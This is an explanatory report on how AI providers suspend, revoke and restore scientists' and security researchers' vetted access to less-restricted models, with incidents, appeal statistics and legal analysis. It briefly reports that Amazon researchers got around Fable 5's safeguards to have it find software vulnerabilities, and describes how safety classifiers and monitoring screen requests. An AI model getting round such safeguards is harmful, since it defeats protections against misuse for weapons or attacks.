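# Suspension, appeal and reinstatement when a researcher's vetted AI access is withdrawn

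## Vetted access to scientific AI and the ways it can be withdrawn

Vetted access is permission to use a less restricted AI model, or a less restricted setting of one, after checks on the user's identity, institution and purpose. The provider, the company that runs the model, decides who gets this permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both run vetted-access programmes for biologists and security specialists, because their general models block much of the routine work in those professions. A provider can also withdraw access, temporarily or permanently, and the researcher who loses it may have done nothing wrong. How the provider should do this is a question of due process, which means fair procedure before a person loses something, or soon after. Its core elements are notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them.

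### Why the strongest models block professional biology

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work isolating the components of snake venom that crash a victim's blood pressure. A request for help with either task could look much the same whether it came from a drug company or an attacker, and Anthropic expects capable attackers to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. In its assessments, the company also found that Fable 5, the general model it released in June 2026, outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker help that no other source offers.

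Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers. When a classifier fires, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, a model that is weaker at biology. Anthropic deliberately made the block broad, and it caught many requests that were almost certainly harmless. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while its researchers refined the classifiers. In August Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its testing about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for their research.

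Better classifiers would help these biologists only up to a point, because a classifier assesses the request without information about the person making it. Under vetted access, the provider finds out who the researcher is, where they work and why they are asking, and then relaxes some of the safeguards for them.

Vetted access does not relax every safeguard. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by a life-sciences consultancy, cites Anthropic's technical documentation to show that classifiers still run on the model for vetted users and cover the same categories of harm. A vetted virologist can therefore trigger a classifier while doing the work the provider approved.

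### The biology programmes in late 2026

OpenAI's main programme for biologists is Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers the company's mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms, which admit organisations rather than individual scientists. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. They must also describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and supply further documents if OpenAI asks for them, whether before approval or at any time afterwards. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. Users may then do only the work described in the approved application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised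 teaching.

A laboratory that needs more can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model that OpenAI built for life sciences research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that OpenAI was extending the model to selected US government and allied partners in public health and biodefence. OpenAI also set up a sponsored track, Rosalind Biodefense, for teams that build defences against biological threats, and qualified applicants from any country may apply. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which has access, works to speed up vaccines against epidemics, including an Ebola outbreak that was under way at the time of the announcement. Suspending its access by mistake could slow that work.

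Institutions that already have a service agreement can also ask their account representative about OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Under the program, the models answer questions on dual-use topics in more detail but still withhold anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Its main attraction is Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable but has looser safeguards for vetted users. In late August 2026 Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants, and other biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models. The company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as available to "a set of US organizations". By November, when Mythos 5.2 was out, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos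 5.2*, invited life sciences researchers to apply, though Anthropic admits only vetted organisations. Anthropic also monitors Mythos use more closely, by default retaining data from it for 30 days to check for misuse.

Anthropic developed the programme and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and in September was coordinating with officials on how to widen access to Mythos 5.1 at home and abroad. The company did not specify whether officials approve individual laboratories. If they do, Anthropic may not be free to restore a laboratory's access on its own judgement. Similarly, in June 2026 OpenAI gave the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so at the administration's request.

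### The cybersecurity programmes

Security work poses the same problem as biology. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to patch them or exploit them. OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026. It relies on identity and trust checks, with a further, invitation-only route for teams that need still more permissive models.

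Anthropic followed with two schemes in about April. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program was for a broader group of vetted security professionals. In October, Anthropic relaunched the second scheme with three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models.

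Anthropic's security schemes are older and larger than its biology programme. According to Anthropic, one expansion of Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Most of the public evidence about withdrawals comes from security researchers, because more of them have had accounts, and for longer. That evidence needs care when applied to biology. A company can often patch a software flaw within days of an attack, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, so a provider has reason to act on weaker suspicion against a virologist than against a penetration tester.

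The stakes for a person who loses access are similar in cybersecurity and science. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, whereas advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. A laboratory without vetted access is in a similar position when it competes for grants against laboratories that have it.

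### Six things that can happen to a virologist

The table uses the example of a university virologist whose laboratory has vetted access for vaccine research. It lists the ways the laboratory could have failed to get that access, or could lose some or all of it.

| Form | What it means | The virologist's case | How access comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | The provider refuses an application from someone who does not yet have vetted access | The laboratory applies for the first time and the provider turns it down | A new application |
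| Restriction | The provider cuts access in part: fewer permitted topics, a weaker model or closer monitoring | The virologist may still analyse genomes but gets no help with growing viruses | The provider lifts the limit |
| Suspension | The provider stops access for a time while it establishes the facts; the grant still exists | The provider locks the virologist out on Monday and asks about Sunday's queries | The provider ends the suspension |
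| Revocation | The provider decides to end the grant | The provider concludes that the work went beyond the approved purpose | An appeal or a new application |
| Expiry | The grant runs out at a point fixed in advance | The approved vaccine project finishes, and the grant with it | Renewal |
| Account ban | The provider closes the whole account, ordinary use included | The virologist cannot even use the model to draft a letter | A successful appeal against the ban |

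A single blocked request is none of these. If a classifier sends one question to a weaker model and the next question goes through, the user's access grant hasn't changed. A restriction begins when the limit applies to the user and remains in place.

Denial and expiry also differ from the other four because the provider takes away nothing the virologist was still entitled to use. Revocation does more harm than denial because by then the laboratory has planned experiments around the model and may have promised a funder the results. Expiry requires no accusation, so it is a tempting way to remove a troublesome user quietly. A provider that refuses renewal because of a suspicion has in effect revoked the grant, and the virologist has the same need to know why.

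Suspension and revocation initially have the same effect on a researcher, who can no longer log in. A provider suspends access when it does not yet know enough to let the work continue, and revokes it when it has reached a conclusion about the laboratory. A suspension that lasts for months while nobody investigates the facts is a suspension in name only.

After any of these except an account ban, the virologist can still use the general models. How useful they are depends on the work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, the vetted model scored 75.3% and the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. The gap was far smaller on a protein-design test, 85.1% against 82.6%, but Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards for that comparison, and ordinary users cannot switch them off. A protein designer who loses vetted access may well be hindered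 more by the safeguards than by the weaker model.

Any of these measures can apply to one person or a whole institution. In OpenAI's biology programme, the customer is the organisation, so a university virologist works under the university's access and has none of their own to defend. This leaves it unclear whom the provider should write to when something goes wrong.

### Why providers withdraw access

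Access is usually withdrawn because of flagged content, a stolen login, a changed job, a false application, a colleague's breach, a government order or a technical failure. Only a knowingly false application necessarily implies fault. A colleague's breach, a government order or a technical failure doesn't imply any fault by the virologist, and in the other cases the provider has to find out whether the virologist was at fault.

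Of the reasons for withdrawing access, flagged content is the hardest to interpret. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats, but that description of the research doesn't establish what the scientists intended. The flagged words may not be the user's own, either. According to Anthropic's help centre, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, the classifiers also scan connected files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats. A virologist could therefore trigger a flag by attaching another scientist's published paper on how a virus spreads. If the provider then treats the virologist as dangerous, the result is a false positive, meaning a legitimate user wrongly flagged.

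A virologist whose login is stolen is a victim, but suspending the account quickly is still right. It also protects the virologist, since the thief's queries would otherwise continue to be recorded under the virologist's name. OpenAI requires organisations in its biology programme to report suspected unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours, so a university that suspects a theft and delays reporting it beyond that has broken the programme's terms, even if nobody there was at fault for the theft itself.

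Something similar happens when a researcher changes jobs. The provider vetted a particular person at a particular institution for a particular purpose, and a move to another university changes the institution and perhaps the purpose. Access should stop, without any suggestion of misconduct. But OpenAI's terms treat failing to report outdated information as a material breach of contract, just like giving false or misleading information on the application. The same clause therefore covers an impostor who invented a laboratory and an administrator who forgot to update a form, although only the impostor has shown that the provider should never have trusted them.

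A colleague's breach can affect researchers who knew nothing about it. In its AI for Science programme, Anthropic takes action when the rate of violations across an organisation's prompts reaches certain levels. That programme gives researchers free credits for standard models and involves no vetted access, but if a provider applied the same measure to a vetted laboratory, one careless doctoral student could trigger action against the whole group.

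The clearest example of users losing access through no fault of their own came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, limiting Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive, and both models went offline, including Mythos 5, despite its hand-picked users. Anthropic later explained that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. On 27 June the company announced that the government would let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) quoted from the Commerce Secretary's letter, which cleared "certain trusted partners". Nobody had accused the partners of wrongdoing, so none could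 have regained access sooner by proving its innocence.

Technical faults can also cut off access, and they are easy to overlook. A provider's system might drop the laboratory from its list of approved accounts during an update, or fail to match the virologist's new university email address to the old one. To the virologist, this looks just like a suspension. An engineer can fix it in minutes once someone notices, but if a message hints at a policy violation, the virologist may contact a lawyer instead of the help desk.

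The provider often cannot tell these causes apart when the first alert arrives. Suppose the virologist's account sends twenty questions about viral mutations at three in the morning. The log would look the same whether the virologist was up late with a grant deadline, a student had borrowed the password, or a thief had bought it.

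## What providers do now when they withdraw access

OpenAI's terms do not require it to find out which of these explanations is right before it withdraws the virologist's access. Anthropic's announcement of its biology programme does not address the question. Both companies let users appeal ordinary account bans, and several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well those appeals work for people with vetted access.

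### What the terms allow

Every organisation that applies to OpenAI's biology programme accepts an addendum to its service agreement. The addendum lets OpenAI decide "in its sole discretion" what it needs to do to protect its services or its business. OpenAI may suspend access, end it without a refund, ask for more documents, or let the work continue under extra conditions. The addendum has no rule for choosing between these options and no limit on how long a suspension may last.

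The addendum requires OpenAI to give notice only when it changes the terms, and posting the new version on the application page is enough. It gives a laboratory that is losing access no right to notice, reasons or an appeal, though whether discretion this broad is lawful is a separate question. The addendum is more specific about the laboratory's own duties. For example, the laboratory must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties after "any use" of the laboratory's credentials that breaks the terms, which could include use by a thief. A university that already had a signed agreement with OpenAI may have negotiated better protection against that liability.

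Anthropic's clause for security professionals is narrower. The help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets the company "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time, also at its sole discretion, but only "if we see activity that violates our policies". A security firm could at least argue that it had broken no policy, but it is unclear who would hear the argument, because the page doesn't mention an appeal process for withdrawal.

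Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. The page does not specify whether a firm that has lost its access can also reapply. Even if it can, a new application is a poor substitute for an appeal, because the reviewer examines the firm's credentials, while the dispute may be about what one of its employees typed. Reapplying may also be slow. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, where high demand was causing longer waits. It has no target for the highest tier, which it reviews together with the US government.

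Some suspensions under the scheme are automatic. If a company gives more people access than its tier allows, all its workspaces (separate areas of its account) lose access until the number comes back down. From 15 December 2026, a workspace in the lowest tier will also need stronger login security and can no longer use long-lived access keys. These suspensions are easy to resolve because the administrator can see which requirement the workspace fails and fix it without asking anyone. Anthropic is stricter with a firm that uses the programme to serve its own customers without separate approval, and treats this as grounds for removal.

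By default, the cyber scheme requires human review of automated safety flags, which could protect legitimate users. Anthropic gives this requirement as the reason most customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service cannot yet join. However, Anthropic does not promise that a person will review a flag before access is withdrawn, and it does not always promise a warning. In *Legal and compliance*, it reserves the right to enforce its rules on login methods without prior notice, so a laboratory that connects its own software to Claude in a forbidden way could lose access before being told.

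Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place, so biologists need the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's announcement described who the programme was for and which model it would unlock, but gave no terms for suspension, withdrawal or appeal. Participants' contracts may include such terms, which a virologist would want to read before deciding whether to plan a two-year project around Mythos.

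### Appealing against an ordinary ban

A researcher who loses the whole account has to use the same appeal route as any other customer. At Anthropic, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, and the Safeguards team can then investigate. The user can export data from the account, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A restricted export could hurt a virologist's defence, because it might leave out the conversations the virologist needs to explain. Anthropic gives no deadline for a decision and warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

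Anthropic has a separate route for members of an organisation it has paused because of unusual activity. A member whose own account is in good standing can see at login that the organisation is on hold and click a button to request a review. This suits a university laboratory better than the ban form does, because the virologist can request a review without waiting for the university's administrator or having to answer a personal accusation.

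Anthropic has also introduced identity checks for some users it has flagged but not banned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and lets Anthropic ask for a government ID and a selfie, which the identity-checking company Persona compares. Anthropic's spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, presented the check as a path to appeal for users who would otherwise lose access entirely. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the check does not apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers. The consequences of refusing it are unclear. The check could help a user whom Anthropic suspects of being somebody else, but it would do little for a vetted virologist who has already proved their identity and now has to explain their queries.

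OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces a ban. Users who receive no email can use a form or contact the help centre. In early November 2026, a wave of users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without emailing them. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan who reported being banned without an email, despite having joined an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity and protected the account with a physical security key. The subscriber guessed that logging in through VPN servers in different regions had caused the ban. OpenAI's support account replied on the company's forum with a list of the appeal routes but gave no reason.

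Other users in the same wave complained of very fast refusals. One, whom OpenAI accused of a link to a previously banned account, reported a refusal about an hour after appealing. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article on the VPN comparison site VPNLab.io, cites another user who sent a detailed second appeal and got a rejection in about a minute. A person could have read the first user's appeal within the hour, but if the second user timed the rejection correctly, probably nobody studied that appeal before rejecting it.

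Some appeals succeed. In a forum post titled *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a penetration tester with 12 years' experience says that OpenAI lifted a first warning after the tester explained the work. OpenAI upheld a second warning, issued on 14 June 2026, although the tester says that all the work was on authorised systems. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later, the company restored the account, apologised, and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

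OpenAI banned a recruiter for security jobs and rejected the appeal with a standard message that closed the case to further requests. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter argues that the ban was triggered by offensive-security terms in candidates' CVs, which the recruiter had been pasting into ChatGPT. This is plausible, but someone who deserved a ban might give a similar account. The reverse engineer's case is better evidence of a false positive because OpenAI reportedly conceded the mistake.

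### Lost access to OpenAI's cyber models in August 2026

OpenAI's security project, Daybreak, has its own models for approved users. On 11 August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that the company had added two tiers, Blue and Red. About a week later, some users approved for the Blue model lost access to it. Three of them described what happened in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The details, including what support told them, come from the users themselves.

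The user who started the thread had had access for more than a month when the models disappeared and the programme's page went back to showing the form for first-time applicants. The user had received no email or warning and had not changed the account or subscription. Support suggested verifying again, but the user hesitated because the original verification had succeeded and a second attempt might create a new problem.

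Support then confirmed that a recent technical issue had removed access from a limited number of users, and told the user to reapply. The user reapplied and was refused with the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." The user told support that OpenAI had already approved the account before its own fault removed access. Support replied that it could not reset the verification, restore the earlier result or change the new one, which it described as a "definitive eligibility result".

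A second user, who had been working with the Blue model until 18 August, got the same refusal the next day. The user also got an error when trying to open old chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and so lost access to past work. The third exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's AI support, turned on extra security settings and verified again at its suggestion, but support would not change the account's status or tell the user what it was.

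If the posts are accurate, this should have been an easy mistake to correct. OpenAI had approved the first user a month earlier, accepted that a technical issue had removed the access, and did not accuse the user of any wrongdoing. But support apparently could not restore an existing grant. It could only ask the user to apply again, and the application process did not take the earlier approval into account. The accidental suspension therefore had the effect of a revocation, although nobody had decided to revoke the access.

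A better explanation for the refusals may be that OpenAI tightened its criteria when it introduced the new tiers, so some existing users no longer qualified. The timing fits, but the support replies don't confirm it. Users in that position would still need to know which criterion they failed and whether they could do anything about it.

The August users could not appeal either. In a separate thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an OpenAI employee told a security researcher that verification for the programme "does not support retries or appeals", and that staff could not override a result or explain it in detail. The researcher suspected a bug, because the page kept offering another try and a colleague on the same team had passed after several attempts on different devices. The rule is harsh on first-time applicants, but they at least have not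 yet built any work around the model. Reapplying was the only way back that support offered the August users.

### OpenAI's mass suspension in June 2026

Two months earlier, OpenAI had corrected a different mistake within a day. The incident began on 5 June 2026, although an OpenAI employee later gave the date as 5 July. OpenAI said on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but did not say how many. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status updates by the monitoring service Pingoru, gives the times.

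OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. It prematurely marked the incident as resolved at 16:09. At 20:53 it announced that all affected users should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it said it was finding more. It finished restoring access at 06:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after the first update. Most of these users did not have to prove anything, because OpenAI looked for the wrongly suspended accounts itself.

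Appealing early may have made things worse for some users. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) described appealing immediately and receiving what looked like an automatic refusal. According to Madbaron, OpenAI told everyone later that day to wait while it fixed the problem, then restored the accounts of people who had not appealed, but Madbaron stayed banned. Support said by email that it could not override or review a final appeal decision, and that the frustration was understandable "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

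An OpenAI employee disputed this version on the forum, saying that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron recalled that the ban "probably" came on a Thursday, which supports the employee's timing, since the mass suspension was on Friday 5 June. But Madbaron also recalled that the notice to wait appeared later the same day, which is evidence against it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was a mistake.

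Both sides agree, however, that once OpenAI has issued a final appeal decision, its support staff cannot reverse it or start a second review. This rule saves reviewers from hearing the same complaint repeatedly, but it needs an exception for new facts. If OpenAI discovers a fault in its system, it should reopen every appeal it refused while the fault was active.

### The government order that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

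The export control directive that shut down Anthropic's newest models that same month targeted foreign nationals, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American.

No one could have decided an individual user's appeal. Anthropic could not restore a user's access without breaching the directive, and the government had made no finding about any particular user that it could reconsider. The dispute went instead to talks between AI executives and officials, and to the press. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quoted Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, who had reviewed an analysis of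 the Amazon research on Fable. He told reporters on a call that he had found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, an argument that an appeal body would have wanted to hear.

Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regained access to Mythos 5 first. The government later lifted the export controls, and Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 remained open only to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. A trusted partner abroad would therefore have waited longer than an American one with the same record.

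Biologists lost little from the government order in June, because Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology and Anthropic had not yet enrolled anyone in its biology programme. A similar order now could interrupt vetted laboratories mid-experiment. Anthropic could not overturn the order, but it could tell each laboratory in writing that the order caused the interruption and that the laboratory had done nothing wrong.

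### How often Anthropic overturns a ban

Individual cases cannot show how common mistakes are. Anthropic (2025) publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans, starting with figures for late 2024. In the table, the appeal rate is appeals divided by bans, and the overturn rate is overturned bans divided by appeals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
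|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The latest period is very different from the others. Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and overturned about 25 times as many bans (Anthropic, 2026). The appeal rate hardly changed, but the overturn rate tripled. The published totals don't show whether this is because Anthropic made more mistakes or because its reviewers became better at finding them.

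Comparisons over time also need care because Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. If the definition did change, that may explain part of the increase.

People who appeal are probably unlike people who don't, so the 10.6% is an unreliable estimate of the share of all bans that were wrong. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, while a scientist who has lost a year of notes has a strong reason to appeal. This would make 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, too high an estimate for bans as a whole. On the other hand, reviewers may uphold mistaken bans, and some wrongly banned users give up without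 appealing.

A simple model makes the missing information clear. Let *w* be the share of bans that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *c* the share of those appeals in which the reviewer catches the mistake. If reviewers never reinstate anyone who deserved the ban, then:

overturned bans = all bans × *w* × *a* × *c*

For the first half of 2026, *w* × *a* × *c* is 42,000 divided by 11.4 million, or about 0.37%. If every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers caught every mistake, *w* would also be 0.37%. If half of them appealed and reviewers caught half the mistakes, *w* would be about 1.5%, or 168,000 accounts. If one in ten appealed and reviewers again caught half, it would be 7.4%, or 840,000 accounts. Anthropic publishes neither *a* nor *c*, so all these results fit its totals.

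The false-positive rate, strictly defined, is the share of legitimate users whom the provider wrongly flags. It differs from *w*, and calculating it also requires the number of legitimate users. The overturn rate is uncertain too, because Anthropic publishes the number of appeals but not how many it decided in the same period. If many were still undecided at the end of June, the share of decided appeals that succeeded was higher than 10.6%.

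None of these figures covers vetted biologists, because Anthropic's biology programme had no participants until after the latest period ended. The totals also mix very different cases, including accounts opened from unsupported countries, and Anthropic does not separate vetted security professionals from everyone else. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company relies on classifiers to enforce its usage policy. A virologist's daily work contains far more that could trigger a classifier than most people's does, and vetting should already have kept out most impostors. Mistakes are therefore probably a larger share of the flags on vetted biologists than of the flags on the general public. Checking this would require Anthropic to publish separate figures for flags, withdrawals and successful appeals in the biology programme.

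## What the law requires of a private provider

No general US law requires Anthropic to publish those figures or to hear an appeal from a virologist who has lost access. European law requires more, but legislators wrote much of it for social networks and online marketplaces, and it doesn't suit a vetted AI model well.

### Why due process binds governments and not companies

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. Neither amendment limits private companies. Under the state action doctrine, a person can bring a due process claim only over conduct for which a government is responsible.

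In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court applied the state action doctrine to an electricity company that had disconnected Catherine Jackson over unpaid bills. She argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The company had at least a partial monopoly, the state regulated it heavily, and it had filed its rule on disconnections with the regulator. The Court still treated the disconnection as a private act. An AI company's ties to government are usually looser than the electricity company's were.

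A virologist at a state university may have a claim against the university, because it is part of government. In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), a public university in Nevada suspended its basketball coach under pressure from the NCAA, the private body that runs college sport. The Supreme Court treated the suspension as the university's official act but held that the NCAA was not a state actor. A provider that tells a state university to lock out a professor would be in much the same position as the NCAA.

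### How much "sole discretion" allows

The provider's remaining legal duties come from the contract. Courts in nearly every US state read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into contracts, and it matters most where one side has discretionary power over the other. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where courts enforce the duty but rarely use it to contradict an express term.

*Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995) shows that a contract can leave little of the implied duty of good faith. Warner held the rights to Tom Waits's early recordings under a contract that let it choose not to market them. When Warner refused a licence because Waits objected, the company that had sold it the rights sued. The California appeal court sided with Warner. It would use the duty to override such a clause only if the contract would otherwise promise nothing of substance, and Warner had guaranteed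 minimum payments. A university that gets other services from OpenAI under the same agreement would face a similar result if it challenged the withdrawal of a researcher's vetted access.

*Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a New York case, is more encouraging. A student's score on a college entrance exam rose by 410 points between two sittings, and the testing company suspected that somebody else had sat the second one. The student sent evidence that he had been ill at the first sitting and that witnesses had seen him at the second, but the company kept relying on its handwriting analysis. New York's highest court held that the company had broken its duty of good faith by failing to consider his evidence.

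But the testing company had promised to consider such evidence, and OpenAI's addendum makes no such promise to a suspended laboratory. The case would help a laboratory most where the provider asks for an explanation and then ignores the answer. Even then the laboratory might gain little, because the student won only proper consideration of his evidence, and the court did not order the company to release the score.

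Clauses that set a condition, as Anthropic's cybersecurity clause does by requiring a policy violation, give a court more to examine. The terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a discounted subscription without vetted access, combine a condition with discretion. Anthropic may revoke the discount from an account that doesn't qualify, but it decides in its sole discretion who qualifies.

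English courts require more of a party that decides facts under a contract. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer disappeared from a tanker, and BP concluded that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court held that BP had to reach such a conclusion rationally and on evidence strong enough for so serious a finding. That reasoning would fit a provider's finding that a virologist had sought help with a weapon. It is less likely to limit a plain right to end the contract, which English courts usually let a party use for its own reasons.

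In all of these places, the virologist may be unable to sue. If the university signed the agreement, the contractual rights normally belong to the university, which may prefer to stay on good terms with the provider.

### When the government helps to decide

The US government has taken part in enrolling Anthropic's first biologists and in reviewing the highest tier of its cybersecurity scheme, which complicates the constitutional position. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed three situations in which a private body can count as a state actor: when it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, when the government compels it to act, or when it acts jointly with the government. Running an AI model is not a traditional government function, so the virologist would have to prove compulsion or joint action.

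Proof of state responsibility must concern the decision that caused the harm. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), New York paid for patients in private nursing homes and regulated the homes closely. When the homes moved some patients to cheaper care, those patients argued that the state was responsible. The Court disagreed, because doctors and nursing homes had made the medical judgements. The state would have been responsible only if it had coerced the decision, or encouraged it so strongly that the decision counted as the state's own.

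*American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999) comes closer to a suspension. Pennsylvania let insurers that had filed a form with a state office stop paying for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer examined whether it was necessary. The Court again held that the decision was private, even though state law had authorised the pause.

By that reasoning, joint enrolment alone would not make a later withdrawal state action. Suppose an Anthropic classifier flags the virologist and Anthropic's staff withdraw access under company policy. A court would probably treat the withdrawal as private action, even if an official had helped approve the laboratory six months earlier.

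A tip from an official probably wouldn't make the provider a government actor either. In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), a California election office flagged a user's post to Twitter, which later suspended the user. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Twitter had applied its own rules and remained a private actor.

The virologist's case is much stronger if officials take part in the withdrawal. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), a creditor used a state procedure under which a court clerk and a sheriff froze a debtor's property. The Supreme Court held that the creditor had acted jointly with the state. Anthropic's programme would be closer to that case if an official could vote on removing a laboratory or veto its return. It isn't clear from the public descriptions of the programme whether any official has either power.

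An outright order, such as the June 2026 export control directive, is the government's own act, so the virologist should challenge the government. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for obeying such an order. Damages would be hard to get because the main statute for suing over constitutional violations covers people acting under state law, and this programme is federal. An injunction against the officials is more realistic, although courts defer heavily to the executive on related questions such as security clearances. If the order rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the virologist also can't use the usual statutory route for challenging an agency's decision.

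The virologist must prove both state action and the loss of something the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to rehire a teacher after a one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in the job because he had no legitimate claim of entitlement to renewal. Access that a provider may end in its sole discretion looks similar, so the clause that protects OpenAI against claims by its customers could also help the government defeat the virologist's constitutional claim.

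A researcher could also claim a protected interest in their reputation, but under *Paul v. Davis* (1976) they must show that officials both damaged it and took away some legal right or status. A virologist might meet that test if officials named them as a biosecurity risk and had a state laboratory dismiss them. A court would apply the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which determines how much procedure is due, only after finding a protected interest.

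Foreign researchers abroad are worse off, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a dispute over US funding for foreign charities, that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A virologist in Lyon who lost access because of a US government order would have to rely on European law, which would probably provide no remedy against the order.

### What the Digital Services Act covers

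The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of many online services procedural rights against private companies. Four of its articles deal with suspension.

| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users | A statement of reasons with the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision |
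| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | A free complaint for at least six months after the decision, with qualified staff supervising the answer |
| 21 | Online platforms | Review by a certified outside body, normally within 90 days, whose decision does not bind the platform |
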